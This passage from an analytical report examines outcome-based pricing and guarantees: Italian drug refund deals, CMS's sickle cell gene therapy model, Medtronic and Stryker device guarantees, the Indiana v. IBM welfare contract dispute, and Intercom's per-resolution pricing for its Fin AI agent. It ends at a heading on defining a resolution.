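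Payback totals alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the registries' data could help. Comparing recorded failures with paid claims would reveal missed refunds, and checking how long patients who met the threshold lived would help show whether it was too lenient. Testing for inflated prices is harder because it requires similar drugs sold without refund terms. Xoxi, Facey and Cicchetti complain that AIFA had published patients' characteristics for some diseases, but not their clinical outcomes or the type of deal involved.

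A manufacturer that pays back little may still have had a lot at stake, because payment by result puts at risk the full price of each patient's treatment up to the check. As in Britain, the weakness is that a manufacturer can do little to improve a drug after selling it. But it can steer the drug towards patients who are likely to respond. The registries' entry rules already do this, though Trotta and colleagues could not estimate how much money or unnecessary treatment the rules saved.

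### Whether Italy still pays by result

Payment by result seems to survive in Italy on a small scale. AIFA describes it as a current arrangement and reports that manufacturers paid €4.7 million under such deals in 2025, though some of that money may have settled old treatments. By contrast, AIFA says that most risk-sharing deals have closed and that they produced no refunds in 2025. Xoxi, Rumi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no payment-by-result deals remained active, although they also counted 20 in 2020.

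Refunds from payment by result fell from about €31 million in 2020 to less than a sixth of that in 2025. They now make up 9% of the refunds that pass through the registries and less than 2% of the €262.4 million that manufacturers returned in 2025 under all the agreements AIFA counts. Most of the rest came from limits on total spending and volume discounts. One spending limit, on a group of cystic fibrosis drugs, produced €122.4 million, 26 times as much as all payment-by-result deals combined.

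Administrative work seems to be one reason for the change. Doctors and pharmacists have to keep entering data for as long as a registry stays open. Of the 283 registries AIFA had opened by the end of 2019, only 77 had closed, and some had run for more than a decade. A discount doesn't require agreement about whether a patient has responded. Xoxi, Facey and Cicchetti also link the shift to 2017, when AIFA adopted a new way of judging whether drugs were innovative and began to prefer registries that only checked whether patients qualified.

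### Paying once for a benefit that has to last

Measuring outcomes matters more for gene therapies, because the buyer pays in full before anyone knows how long the benefit will last. Sickle cell disease is an inherited disorder in which misshapen red blood cells block blood vessels, causing severe pain and damaging organs. In December 2023 American regulators approved two gene therapies for it. Vertex lists Casgevy at $2.2 million per patient, and Genetix lists Lyfgenia at $3.1 million.

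Between 50% and 60% of Americans with the disease have Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes that the states and the federal government fund together. States can negotiate outcome-linked contracts themselves, but they told the federal government they struggle to. They have to agree on outcomes with the manufacturer and then track patients for years. They also have little bargaining power, because the law requires them to cover the drugs and patients have few alternatives.

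The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, therefore negotiated with both manufacturers on the states' behalf. Under its Cell and Gene Therapy Access Model, a manufacturer pays a state a rebate if the therapy does less good than expected. CMS's *Cell and Gene Therapy (CGT) Access Model Request for Applications* (2024) listed four outcomes that it wanted manufacturers to consider:

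- whether patients still need blood transfusions for the disease;
- how often they need medical care for a pain crisis;
- how much haemoglobin that resists sickling their blood contains;
- how they rate their own quality of life, including fatigue and crises they manage at home.

Each measure compensates for weaknesses in the others. Billing records are cheap to collect, but they omit crises that patients endure at home. A blood test shows whether the therapy has changed the blood, but not whether the patient feels better. Patients can report how they feel in surveys, but some will not answer them.

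These were CMS's opening requests, and the final terms may differ. CMS's *CGT Access Model Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in September 2026, confirms that the manufacturers accepted outcome-based terms but gives neither the benchmarks nor the size of the rebates, so outsiders cannot calculate the fee at risk. CMS's 2024 request also allowed for guaranteed rebates and volume discounts, so a state could receive a large rebate that depended little on whether patients recovered.

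CMS, rather than a manufacturer, collects the data and decides whether the therapy has met the benchmarks. Treatment centres must join a national transplant registry before Medicaid will pay them for giving the therapy. The registry collects laboratory results and, if patients agree, surveys them for up to five years after treatment.

The contract also covers a cost of treatment that a refund would not. Before either gene therapy, patients have chemotherapy that can leave them infertile. The manufacturers must pay to collect and freeze eggs, sperm or reproductive tissue and store them for at least five years, even when the therapy works. CMS suggested in 2024 that the experience might help states negotiate contracts in which manufacturers pay to treat their therapies' side effects. Such a contract would go further than a refund, because the seller would pay for some of the harm as well as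 losing revenue.

By late 2026, 32 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico were taking part, together covering 84% of Medicaid patients with sickle cell disease. But the first state joined only in March 2025, and the first evaluation is due in 2027. In an example from CMS's 2024 request, measurement starts six months after treatment and lasts three years, and settling the rebates then takes up to two more. On that timetable, measurement for even the first patient would not finish until 2028.

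CMS is expanding the model before those results arrive. On 27 October 2026 it invited applications to add other therapies, according to *Experts Pitch National Risk Pool to Fund Gene Therapy Access* (Shaw, 2026). More patients may also qualify for the existing therapies, because the American drug regulator extended Casgevy's approval to children as young as two (FDA, 2026).

### Patients who move, small groups and the lowest price

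When a patient changes health plans after a successful gene therapy, the savings go to the new insurer, not the one that paid millions for the treatment. Sujith Ramachandran of the consultancy Trinity Life Sciences told a conference in October 2026 that one in five Americans leave their health plan each year. If every patient had that chance of leaving, fewer than half would still be with the same insurer after three and a half years, when measurement would end in CMS's example.

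The original insurer can also miss a failure. If a patient has a pain crisis after switching insurers, the hospital bills the new one. This lowers *q*, the chance in the earlier formula that someone detects the failure, and so reduces the manufacturer's expected loss. CMS therefore made changes of coverage one of the terms to negotiate. Carmen Witsken of the Alliance of Community Health Plans proposed a more ambitious solution, a national fund that all insurers would pay into, with contracts that follow patients between plans.

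Shaw reports an estimate that such a fund would cost 11 cents per insured person per month for the two sickle cell therapies. The estimate assumes that 5% of 90,000 patients are eligible, that 5% of those receive treatment, and that manufacturers give 25% rebates. That comes to 225 patients nationwide, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of a fund that covered many therapies. Doubling the share who receive treatment doubles the cost to 22 cents.

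With so few patients, results for a single state would be unreliable. Suppose that a therapy fails 10% of the time, as the manufacturer promised, and that a state treats five patients. There is a 41% chance that at least one treatment fails, so a contract that required a rebate whenever a state's failure rate exceeded 10% would often penalise a manufacturer whose therapy had performed as promised. With 225 patients, the failure rate would usually fall within about four percentage points of 10%, which is a strong reason for states to pool their results. Refunding individual failures, as Italy does, avoids the group threshold, though a small state's costs would still vary widely from year to year.

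American price rules have made such refunds riskier for manufacturers. The rebate a manufacturer owes Medicaid depends partly on the lowest price it gives most other buyers. If it refunded a private insurer in full for one failed treatment, that insurer would have paid nothing, and zero could become the price used to set the rebate for every Medicaid patient. CMS now lets manufacturers report several "best prices" when a price depends on outcomes, which removes much of this danger. But CMS warned in its 2024 request that guaranteed and volume-based rebates would not qualify, so a manufacturer combining a simple discount with an outcome guarantee has to structure the deal carefully.

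### What the contracts have done for spending and health

Manufacturers argue that these contracts get new medicines to patients sooner and share the risk while doctors learn how well the drugs work. The claim about speed has some support in research cited by Xoxi, Facey and Cicchetti, which found that such agreements shortened the wait for expensive cancer drugs in Italy's regions. Getting a drug a few months earlier can matter more to a patient with advanced cancer than whether the health service later recovers 3% of its spending.

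National comparisons support the industry's case less well. According to Xoxi, Rumi and colleagues, patients waited an average of 418 days between a drug's authorisation and its availability in Italy, compared with 504 across Europe and 120 in Germany. Countries differ in too many ways for these figures to show what the contracts achieved, and a plain discount might have brought the same drugs to Italy just as quickly.

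Ravi Singh, an executive at Genetix speaking for himself, called the American model "a great step forward" but said it did not solve every problem of paying for gene therapies. He wanted outcome measures that were clinically sound and easy to collect, and contracts that buyers could run consistently and on a large scale. Italy came closer to this than most countries by putting every drug on one national system, but it still moved away from outcome-based deals.

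Trotta and colleagues found little evidence that Italy's agreements reduced spending on medicines, and they cite doubts in a World Health Organization report about whether such agreements make new drugs affordable. Their figures leave out the time doctors and pharmacists spend entering data, so the net return is lower than the payback. For financial deals, they suggest weighing the payback against the cost of setting up and running the agreement, and note that the money may arrive months later than a simple discount would. A buyer that can get 5% off every sale has little reason to build a registry to recover 3%, unless it also needs to know which patients the drug helps.

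Buyers have rarely obtained that knowledge. Trotta and colleagues cite a review of Belgian agreements signed between 2010 and 2015, which found that the agreements had produced no evidence on the questions that prompted them. Another review found that European health services often extended such contracts after they expired. Since 2015, Italian law has required AIFA to reopen price negotiations when a drug in its registries shows less benefit after two years than the agreement specified. Even so, Trotta and colleagues leave open whether registry data have changed which drugs the health service covers.

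It is also hard to show that the contracts improved anyone's health, because Italy's registries include only patients who received the drug. For example, the sarcoma drug Lartruvo entered Italy under a purely financial deal, and a study required by regulators later failed to confirm that it helped patients. Lartruvo lost its authorisation and AIFA closed the drug's registry. Payment by result might not have exposed the problem either, because some tumours stay stable for months whatever the patient takes, and the health service would have paid for each of those patients as a success.

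## Device makers that pay when a complication occurs

Some American device makers promise hospitals money towards the cost of a complication. This comes closer to making the seller pay for a failure than Italy's deals do, because those refund at most what the health service paid for the drug.

Medtronic's TYRX envelope is a mesh pouch that surgeons wrap around a pacemaker or defibrillator before implanting it in the chest. The pouch releases antibiotics and dissolves within weeks. Infections around the implant occur in only 1% to 4% of cases, but they can be fatal, and the hospital may have to remove the device. American hospitals spend an average of $56,000 to $83,000 treating each infected patient, according to *Enabling Improved Patient Outcomes and Reduced Costs* (Mullin, Niemet and colleagues, 2022). One of the paper's five authors works for Medtronic, and the other four work for hospitals.

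In January 2017, Medtronic launched a guarantee for an envelope that goes around an implanted heart device to prevent infection. If a patient gets an infection anyway, Medtronic pays the hospital a fixed $10,000 as a rebate on its purchases of Medtronic heart products. The hospital signs a two-year contract, and the guarantee applies only if the envelope went around a Medtronic device. It first covered infections within six months of the operation, and later within a year.

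Hospitals signed up quickly. Star Tribune's *Medtronic's Tyrx envelopes aimed at reducing heart device infections* (2017) reported more than 140 participating hospitals in June 2017, and MedCity News (2018) reported about 1,000 accounts the following January. Mullin and colleagues write that 1,568 sites had used the envelope in about 92,000 patients by August 2021 and had reported 144 infections. Medtronic paid $1.41 million for 141 of these and rejected the other three as duplicates.

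That comes to about $15 per envelope. Medtronic would not tell the Star Tribune its price, but David Benditt, a cardiologist whom the company pays to speak, put it at several hundred dollars. If the price was $500, Medtronic gave back 3% of what it charged for the envelopes, about the same share as in Italy's outcome-based deals.

Medtronic based the $10,000 rebate on what hospitals lose per infection, which is much less than the cost of treatment because insurers cover most of the bill. Estimates of the average loss range from $6,000 to $31,000. With the rebate, a hospital would gain $4,000 at the lowest estimate and still lose $21,000 at the highest.

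### Why one hospital cannot tell whether the envelope works

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial called WRAP-IT, which Medtronic funded (Tarakji, Mittal and colleagues, 2019, *Antibacterial Envelope to Prevent Cardiac Implantable Device Infection*). The trial assigned 6,983 patients to receive the envelope or not, in addition to the usual precautions. Most were having an existing device replaced, upgraded or revised. Within a year, 25 patients with the envelope (0.7%) and 42 without it (1.2%) had a major infection, meaning one that led to further surgery on the device, repeated infection after long-term antibiotics, or death. This was a 40% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 64%.

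Medtronic began selling the guarantee before it had this result. The studies available then were not randomized, and they suggested a much larger benefit from the envelope. One study, cited by the Star Tribune, found infection rates of 0.4% with an older version of the envelope and 2.2% without it.

A hospital's own records are an even weaker guide. At the trial's rates, a hospital that implants 200 devices a year would average 1.4 major infections with the envelope and 2.4 without it. If it compares one year with the envelope to one year without, and infections occur independently, the year with the envelope has a 21% chance of having more infections and a 19% chance of having the same number. So an envelope that works as well as it did in the trial would look useless or harmful 40% of the time.

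To find out how many patients a reliable comparison needs, let *p1* and *p2* be the two infection rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

patients. With rates of 0.7% and 1.2%, that is about 5,900 per group, or 11,800 in total. The hospital would need 59 years.

Even WRAP-IT was smaller than that. If the rates it found are correct, it had only about a 58% chance of reaching a statistically significant result. Khaldoun Tarakji, who led the trial, told HCPLive that infections were rarer than the team had expected, which makes any difference harder to detect. The trial still involved 181 centres in 25 countries, according to Baylor Scott & White Health, a hospital group that took part. The seller paid for the trial, and a 2026 review, *Infection Prevention and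 Device Pocket Management in Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, describes it as still the only large randomised trial of its kind, so buyers depend on it.

The guarantee avoids this problem because Medtronic pays for each infection, whatever caused it. Nobody has to work out whether the envelope failed, the surgeon was careless or the patient was unlucky. But this also makes the payments weak evidence of whether the envelope works.

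### Where the missing claims went

Together, the hospitals in the programme had 92,000 patients, more than enough to distinguish the trial's infection rate with the envelope from its rate without it. At those rates, about 640 patients would get major infections with the envelope and 1,100 without it, and chance alone would rarely change either number by more than 70. But the hospitals reported only 144 major infections, or 0.15% of patients.

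Some of the gap arises because the guarantee covered only six months at first, and because patients who received implants in 2021 had not yet had a full year to develop an infection. Hospitals may also have used the envelope in patients at lower risk than those in the trial. But Mullin and colleagues concede that hospitals may have missed or failed to report some infections, and that some patients may have gone elsewhere for treatment. Three sites with ties to these researchers reported eight infections among 2,368 patients, more than twice the national rate. In Britain the rate was three times the American one. The numbers are small, but they suggest that many American hospitals did not file claims.

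Mullin and colleagues treat the 0.15% as a sign of the envelope's value. They also use the trial's rates to estimate that it prevented 425 infections and saved $23.6 million. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the trial's rates applied, most infections went unclaimed, and if patients really had as few infections as the 0.15% suggests, the envelope probably prevented fewer than 425. The estimated saving also excludes the price of the envelopes. It comes to $256 per envelope, so at $500 each the envelopes cost about twice what they saved. They may still be worth buying to spare patients harm, especially those at high risk.

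If hospitals claimed for 22% of infections (144 out of 640), Medtronic's expected penalty (q × F in the earlier formula) was about $2,200 per infection, or 4% of the lower estimate of treatment costs.

### A guarantee against forgotten sponges

Surgeons use gauze sponges to soak up blood, and occasionally they leave one inside a patient. Nurses count the sponges to prevent this, but they can miscount. The SurgiCount system puts a unique barcode on every sponge. Staff scan each one before and after use, and the software identifies any that are missing.

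An earlier owner of SurgiCount began promising hospitals up to $1 million per incident in 2009. Patient Safety Technologies' *Form 10-K* for 2012 reports no claims by then. The company, which had about 25 employees, bought insurance to cover these payments. The insurance made its promise more believable but moved much of any loss to an insurer.

Stryker bought the company in 2013 and later raised the limit. Stryker's *The SurgiCount Promise* offers up to $5 million in product liability indemnity, plus a refund of the system's extra cost for up to three years. Parmar (2016), in *Money-Back Guarantee in Medical Devices?!*, puts that extra cost at $8 to $10 per operation. For a hospital that performs 10,000 operations a year, the refund could reach $300,000.

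A sponge left inside a patient is rarer than an infected heart device and usually costs more. Stryker's marketing director, Nate Miersma, put the malpractice risk at $600,000, while a Pennsylvania patient safety agency estimated an average total cost of $166,000. Stryker's limit is far above both figures, but Medtronic's $10,000 covers less than a fifth of the cost of treating an infection.

Stryker could make such a large promise partly because the event is unambiguous, and an X-ray can usually show whether a sponge is still inside the patient. The product also directly addresses the main cause, since most forgotten sponges are left behind after staff mistakenly record the count as correct. The conditions also require the hospital to use the system for every procedure that calls for a sponge count, keep the software's email alerts switched on and monitored, and send Stryker the patient's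 scan record. These requirements address the double moral hazard described earlier. The scan record is also the kind of extra signal that Holmstrom recommends, because it can show whether staff followed the procedure.

But the record can also help Stryker avoid paying. Miersma said in MedCity News' *Stryker is offering a $5M guarantee for its surgical sponges* (2016) that the money was available "if the technology was what contributed to the problem". *Retained Surgical Items* (Gibbs and Romano, 2025) describes 46 cases of forgotten sponges that led to penalties for hospitals. In two of them, staff had counted the sponges with a barcode or similar device, misread or disbelieved it, and recorded the final count as correct. Gibbs and Romano do not name the brand. Under terms like Stryker's, the seller could argue in such a case that its technology had worked and that staff error had caused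 the problem.

A later Stryker brochure claims no retained sponges in 11 million procedures. *Conflicting Studies on Technology to Reduce RSI's* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2020) describes results at the Mayo Clinic that give this claim some support. Before the clinic adopted a barcode system, staff left an item inside a patient in about one operation in 5,500, and roughly two-thirds of those items were sponges. In the 18 months afterwards they left none. At the clinic's old rate, 11 million procedures would have produced more than 1,300 retained sponges, so even a count near zero would be a large improvement.

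A study of American veterans' hospitals is less encouraging, because hospitals left items in patients about as often after buying counting technology as before. Hospitals with the technology left an item behind in one operation in 18,221, compared with one in 30,593 at hospitals without it. This difference doesn't mean the technology did harm, because the hospitals that bought it already had a high rate, one in 17,508. The study combined several technologies and counted needles and instruments, which sponge systems cannot track, so it may have missed a drop in sponges left behind.

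A before-and-after comparison can mislead here as well. *Retained surgical sponges*, an analysis of hospital incident reports, found that reported cases fell by 93% at five organisations that adopted radio-frequency detection and by 77% at five that did not.

### Compensation, signals and better products

A guarantee can compensate the buyer, signal that the product is good, and give the maker a reason to improve it. The evidence is strongest for compensation. Medtronic made 141 payments and rejected only duplicate claims. There is no public record of a payment under SurgiCount's guarantee, so that promise remains untested.

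A guarantee signals quality only if a seller with a bad product would find it too expensive to copy. If hospitals claimed for every infection, Medtronic would expect to pay $70 per patient for an envelope that worked as well as it did in the trial, and $120 for one that did nothing. The difference is $50, or about $11 if hospitals claim for only 22% of infections. A company charging several hundred dollars for the envelope could easily afford either amount, so even the maker of a useless envelope could have offered the same guarantee.

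Medtronic could also earn the money back on other products. Michael Coyle, who ran its heart business, told investors in 2017 that the guarantee worked like "insurance" for hospitals and was available only with a Medtronic device. He said more doctors were fitting Medtronic devices to patients whose existing wires came from a rival. His account, reported by the Star Tribune, is fairly good evidence that the guarantee helped sales, but it doesn't show whether the buyers were right to be impressed. MedCity News noted that the FDA had sent a warning letter about TYRX in June 2016, which the agency's website still listed as unresolved while Medtronic was selling the guarantee.

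The WRAP-IT trial was a more convincing signal because a disappointing result would have hurt sales everywhere. Buyers can judge the guarantees that some AI vendors and carmakers offer in the same way, by asking how much more a bad product would cost the seller than a good one.

There is little sign that either guarantee improved the product. Halving the infection rate would save Medtronic $35 per envelope if hospitals claimed for every infection, and about $8 at the rate they seem to have claimed. Mullin and colleagues do not attribute any change in the envelope to the guarantee. After seeing the trial's results, Medtronic extended the guarantee to one year. Stryker's promise puts more money at risk, but its main effect may be on hospitals, which have to scan every sponge to qualify.

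American law is one reason such payments tend to stay small. It forbids companies from paying to win business that federal health programmes fund, but it protects warranties that meet conditions listed in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Under a protected warranty, the maker cannot pay more towards a hospital's costs of treating a patient than the price of the products covered, and cannot require the hospital to use its products exclusively. Payments outside these limits carry more legal risk, though they are not automatically illegal. Mintz's *OIG Opinion Illustrates the Need for New AKS Safe Harbors* (2018) describes one manufacturer's plan for hip and knee implants, which offered to refund only the products' price if an infection or failed implant brought the patient back within 90 days.

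The patient gets none of Medtronic's $10,000. Medtronic (2020) reports that an infected patient spends an extra 9 to 18 days in hospital, has a poorer quality of life for six months and pays about $2,000 towards treatment. The patient can still sue. Rick Boothman, then chief risk officer of the University of Michigan Health System, said in Lincoln Daily News' *Medical device makers beef up product guarantees to woo U.S. hospitals* that a manufacturer cannot use such a contract to limit its liability to patients. If a patient brings a claim against a hospital, Stryker's indemnity could help to pay it, but only if Stryker accepts that its technology contributed.

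## Indiana against IBM: a ten-year dispute over whether an automated system had failed

Indiana and IBM spent more than ten years in court over whether a system that helped decide who received welfare had failed badly enough for the state to end the contract and claim damages. Such a system can fail in many ways at once, so its failure is harder to define in a contract than an infection or a sponge left inside a patient.

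In December 2006, Indiana signed a ten-year contract with IBM, worth about $1.3 billion, to modernise how the state handled applications for food stamps, Medicaid and cash assistance. Governor Mitch Daniels had called the existing system "America's worst welfare system". *Postmortem on a Public Sector Contract Collapse* (Heinrich and Malatesta, 2022) reports that 48% of clients under that system found it difficult to reach a caseworker. Under the new design, people would apply online or by phone instead of meeting a caseworker at a county office. Software would manage the scanned documents and the flow of cases, private staff would do much of the remaining work, and the state would still make the final decision on who qualified.

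### What the contract measured

The contract set out the state's policy objectives, including accurate and timely decisions, easier access to services and compliance with the law. But another clause prevented these objectives from adding to IBM's obligations, according to the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016). Eight standards determined whether IBM had performed satisfactorily. Some were concrete, such as keeping to project schedules, but others required more judgement, including the state's own satisfaction and IBM's efforts to help achieve the policy objectives.

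A separate schedule set liquidated damages, sums the parties fix in advance for a missed target so that nobody has to prove the actual loss. Heinrich, an expert witness in the case, and Malatesta found that the schedule dealt almost entirely with process, such as how long callers waited and how clear the scanned documents were. The only measure of results was how many families on welfare took part in work.

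The schedule included accuracy targets, but they would apply only once every county was using the new system, which never happened. Some of the timeliness targets took effect earlier. A vendor can meet a deadline for deciding an application by wrongly refusing it, and without accuracy targets in force, the schedule did little to discourage this. The court did not find that IBM refused applications to meet deadlines, and IBM missed many of its deadlines anyway.

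The credits were also tiny compared with IBM's fees. The law firm Pillsbury put the credits IBM was paying at $500 to $5,000 a month, and the parties had not yet set some of the others. Indiana paid IBM more than $437 million over about three years, or roughly $12 million a month. Even if IBM had missed twenty targets in a month, at $5,000 each, it would have lost less than 1% of that month's fees. Hiring enough staff to answer the phones on time would almost certainly have cost more.

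### What happened to applicants

IBM introduced the system in 12 pilot counties in October 2007. From the start, calls went unanswered and decisions came late. Government Technology reported that federal food stamp officials had written that applications in the pilot region were taking longer than before. The state still approved expanding the system, which eventually reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties. By 2009 the share of mishandled claims had risen from 4.38% to 18.2%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Indiana Threatens to End $1.2 Billion Welfare Contract*.

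Wu's *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* describes applicants facing a zero-tolerance policy for errors, demands to resubmit every document, and long waits on the phone. Thousands of people abruptly and wrongly lost benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* (2011).

IBM's system reached only some counties, while the recession hit the whole state, so comparing counties gives the best evidence of the system's overall effect. Using records of nearly three million people, Wu and Meyer (2023) found in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* that a year of automation reduced food stamp enrolment by 15%, cash assistance by 24% and Medicaid by 4%. Some of those who dropped out may not have qualified. But among existing recipients, needier people were more likely to lose benefits, and much of the fall in Medicaid enrolment persisted after the state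 abandoned IBM's system.

In March 2009, Anne Murphy, the new head of the state's welfare agency, sent IBM a list of 36 problems. IBM replied that many did not correspond to any measure in the contract, but agreed to a corrective plan that took effect on 1 July. In an email the next day, quoted by Heinrich and Malatesta, Murphy told colleagues that the state was preparing for a possible lawsuit and wanted its monitoring contractor to "audit" IBM's performance. From then on, the state monitored IBM partly to build a case against it.

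By September, IBM had added staff and improved its technology, but Murphy reported that applications were moving no faster. The state decided to bring back local offices and face-to-face contact, an arrangement it called the hybrid system. It asked IBM to build this system, but they could not agree on a price. On 15 October 2009, the state gave notice that it was ending the contract.

### The recession, the floods and the state's own requests

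IBM had plausible explanations for the delays. Unemployment in Indiana more than doubled during the recession, which led to far more applications, and floods in 2008 added others. The state also expanded IBM's work eleven times, once to cover a new health insurance programme that attracted many more applicants than the state had forecast. State officials had praised the project. In October 2008 one rated IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten, and two months later Daniels called the new system "far better than what preceded it".

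The contract had a procedure for each of these events. IBM could ask for a change to the terms if the economy turned down sharply, and had to notify the state if a flood prevented it from doing its work, but it did neither. It did ask for more money for the health insurance programme, and received it. The Supreme Court therefore accepted none of these events as an excuse, and did not have to decide how much of the delay each had caused.

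This is a cheap way to settle who caused a problem, and it gives a vendor a reason to report trouble early. But it encourages both sides to negotiate over every surprise. Heinrich and Malatesta reviewed 92 change orders and argue that the orders kept the parties focused on procedural details instead of building trust.

Heinrich and Malatesta also point out that the schedule penalised only IBM, although IBM relied heavily on a subcontractor, Affiliated Computer Services. Some people they interviewed thought the subcontractor did not feel bound by the targets. An AI vendor that builds on another company's model could have the same difficulty unless that company also loses money when the system fails.

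### Why the trial court sided with IBM

Indiana and IBM sued each other in May 2010. The main question was whether IBM had committed a material breach, meaning a failure serious enough to let the state end the contract for cause and claim damages.

In July 2012, after a six-week trial, Judge David Dreyer ruled that the state had not proved a material breach. He accepted that IBM had consistently missed timeliness targets, but found that the state had gained a great deal from the project, including less fraud, lower administrative costs and more welfare recipients in work programmes, and that IBM was still fixing the problems. He treated the liquidated damages as an alternative to meeting the targets, so IBM had met its contractual obligations by paying them.

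"Neither party deserves to win this case," Dreyer wrote (Law360, 2012). He still awarded IBM about $52 million, mostly for subcontracts the state had taken over, plus $10.6 million in interest.

Under Dreyer's reading of the contract, a vendor could process applications late if it paid a few thousand dollars a month. In 2014, the Court of Appeals reversed his ruling on material breach. It said the policy objectives were the "heart of the contract" and concluded that IBM had failed to provide poor people with timely and reliable services.

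### How the Supreme Court weighed purpose against indicators

The Indiana Supreme Court urged the two sides to settle through mediation, but the mediation failed, according to WFYI (2016). In March 2016 the court ruled that IBM had materially breached its contract, though it rejected the Court of Appeals' reasoning.

Indiana judges usually decide whether a breach is material by weighing general factors, such as how much of the expected benefit the injured side has lost and how likely the other side is to put things right. The Indiana Supreme Court held that these factors apply only when a contract has no test of its own. The test in Indiana's contract with IBM was whether a breach, or a series of smaller breaches, was "material considering this Agreement as a whole". That wording is nearly circular, so the court relied on the eight standards and the performance targets to interpret it.

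The contract's policy objectives could not create new duties for IBM, and the court thought the Court of Appeals might have given them too much weight. But IBM's efforts to help achieve those objectives were one of the eight standards, so the objectives still mattered.

The court found that no single failure was a material breach, but that the failures together were. IBM had consistently missed deadlines and had contributed to the state's failure to make timely, accurate decisions and comply with the law. The state was dissatisfied in 2009, and IBM's executives had admitted that it had reason to be. Paying liquidated damages did not excuse these failures, because the contract expressly preserved the state's right to end the agreement.

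The court was less convincing about the benefits that had persuaded Dreyer. It refused to weigh them because, it said, the test concerned IBM's performance, not what each side had gained. But the policy objectives included helping people become self-sufficient and protecting the integrity of the caseload, so progress on work participation and fraud was evidence about IBM's efforts to achieve them. The court counted IBM's failures to meet the objectives but largely ignored its progress toward them. The result may still be right, given how applicants fared, but a vendor signing a similar contract would struggle to predict how a court would judge a mixed record.

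### From $128 million to $78 million

A new trial judge, Heather Welch, calculated the damages in August 2017. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld her figures in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019).

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Owed to the state: extra costs of moving to the hybrid system | $125.0 million |
| Owed to the state: consequential (indirect) losses | $3.0 million |
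| Owed to IBM: subcontracts the state took over | −$40.0 million |
| Owed to IBM: equipment the state kept | −$9.5 million |
| Owed to IBM: extra work the state had ordered | −$0.3 million |
| Net payment to the state | $78.2 million |

According to The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court*, IBM kept its $40 million despite the breach because the state benefited from taking over IBM's subcontracts. IBM owed the state the most that the contract's caps allowed. The state lost two claims for more money. It argued that the $125 million cap should rise to match the fees it had paid, and it sought another $36.5 million for new staff, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Long-running IBM suit against state back before COA*.

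Which side had to pay depended on how the court classified the extra costs of the hybrid system. Justice Geoffrey Slaughter, dissenting in part in 2019, pointed out that IBM had never agreed to build that system, which needed more staff and office space than the original design. He would have treated the extra costs as consequential losses, which the contract capped at $3 million. The state would then have owed IBM about $47 million, unless it could prove other direct losses.

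The net award was 6% of the contract's planned value and 18% of what Indiana had paid IBM. It carried interest only from August 2017. Discounted at the 8% rate used earlier, $78.2 million in August 2017 was worth about $43 million in December 2009, when the contract ended. The state later claimed another $4.3 million in interest, but the Court of Appeals of Indiana rejected the claim in December 2020 in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2020), the case's fourth appeal. By then the lawsuit had lasted more than three times as long as the contract.

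### What the award did for people who lost benefits

The $125 million covered the state's costs of changing systems, and the 2016 and 2019 rulings mention no payment to anyone who had wrongly lost benefits. Applicants were not parties to the contract. They may have gained indirectly, because the hybrid system brought back the local contact that many of them needed, but it did not compensate families who had already gone without food stamps.

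Applicants could appeal a refusal through the state, and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint in May 2008. But CMS wrote to the state in 2009 about reports that it was denying people benefits without properly telling them they could appeal. Some people with the strongest claims may therefore never have appealed.

### Precise targets and broad goals

Indiana could easily enforce its precise indicators. Nobody disputed that IBM had missed timeliness targets or that it had paid the sums due. But those targets were a poor measure of whether eligible people received their benefits. The broader standards came closer to measuring that and led to the large award, but only after three courts had disagreed about how to apply them. The law firm representing the state had collected more than $9 million by 2012, before any court had heard an appeal on material breach, according to The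 Indiana Lawyer's *Ruling for IBM likely first act in legal epic*. Slaughter warned that the damages ruling would lead vendors to avoid Indiana or charge more to cover the risk.

Pillsbury suggests setting larger credits and letting the buyer end a contract when a vendor misses a target for, say, three months in a row. That would probably have shortened this case, although parties can dispute even a precise trigger, as they have over what counts as a resolved conversation. Heinrich and Malatesta would instead make principles such as honesty and reciprocity binding terms of the contract. Those might help the parties cooperate, but a judge would find it no easier to decide whether IBM had shown reciprocity than whether its breach was material.

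Another option is to use an indicator closer to the purpose. An independent reviewer could reconsider a random sample of refused applications each month, and the vendor could pay a fixed sum for each wrongful refusal it caused. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a household $600 in food stamps and the reviewer checks one refusal in twenty. By the earlier formula, the vendor would bear the full loss only if it paid $12,000 for each error found. A contract could direct that money to the households, but the reviewer would first have to find the wrongly refused households outside the sample, about nineteen in every twenty.

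## AI agents paid for each task they complete

Indiana's courts took years to decide whether IBM's system had failed. With AI customer-service agents, the seller usually makes that decision itself, within days of each conversation. Intercom charges 99 cents for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves by chat or email. An online shop, for example, might use Fin to answer customers' questions from the shop's help pages. If Fin can't help and a person has to take over, the shop usually pays nothing.

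Intercom at first charged less for each resolution than it cost to provide. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* that Intercom expected each resolution to cost it $1.21. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, said the company "took a hit on each resolution at the start". Intercom has never published its costs, so the $1.21 figure is second-hand.

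Intercom's cost per resolution falls as Fin succeeds more often, because Intercom also pays for the computing behind failed conversations. Fin resolved about 35% of conversations at launch. If each resolution then cost Intercom $1.21, each conversation cost about 42 cents. At that cost per conversation, Intercom would break even once Fin resolved 43% of conversations. At 65%, a rate Fin later reached, each resolution would cost 65 cents.

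Each extra resolution therefore brings Intercom 99 cents at almost no extra cost, so the company has a strong reason to turn failures into successes. Intercom's Fergal Reid credited only a couple of points of the rise to better underlying models, so most of it probably came from the company's own work on Fin. But the 65% includes every conversation that meets Intercom's generous definition of a resolution.

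### What counts as a resolution

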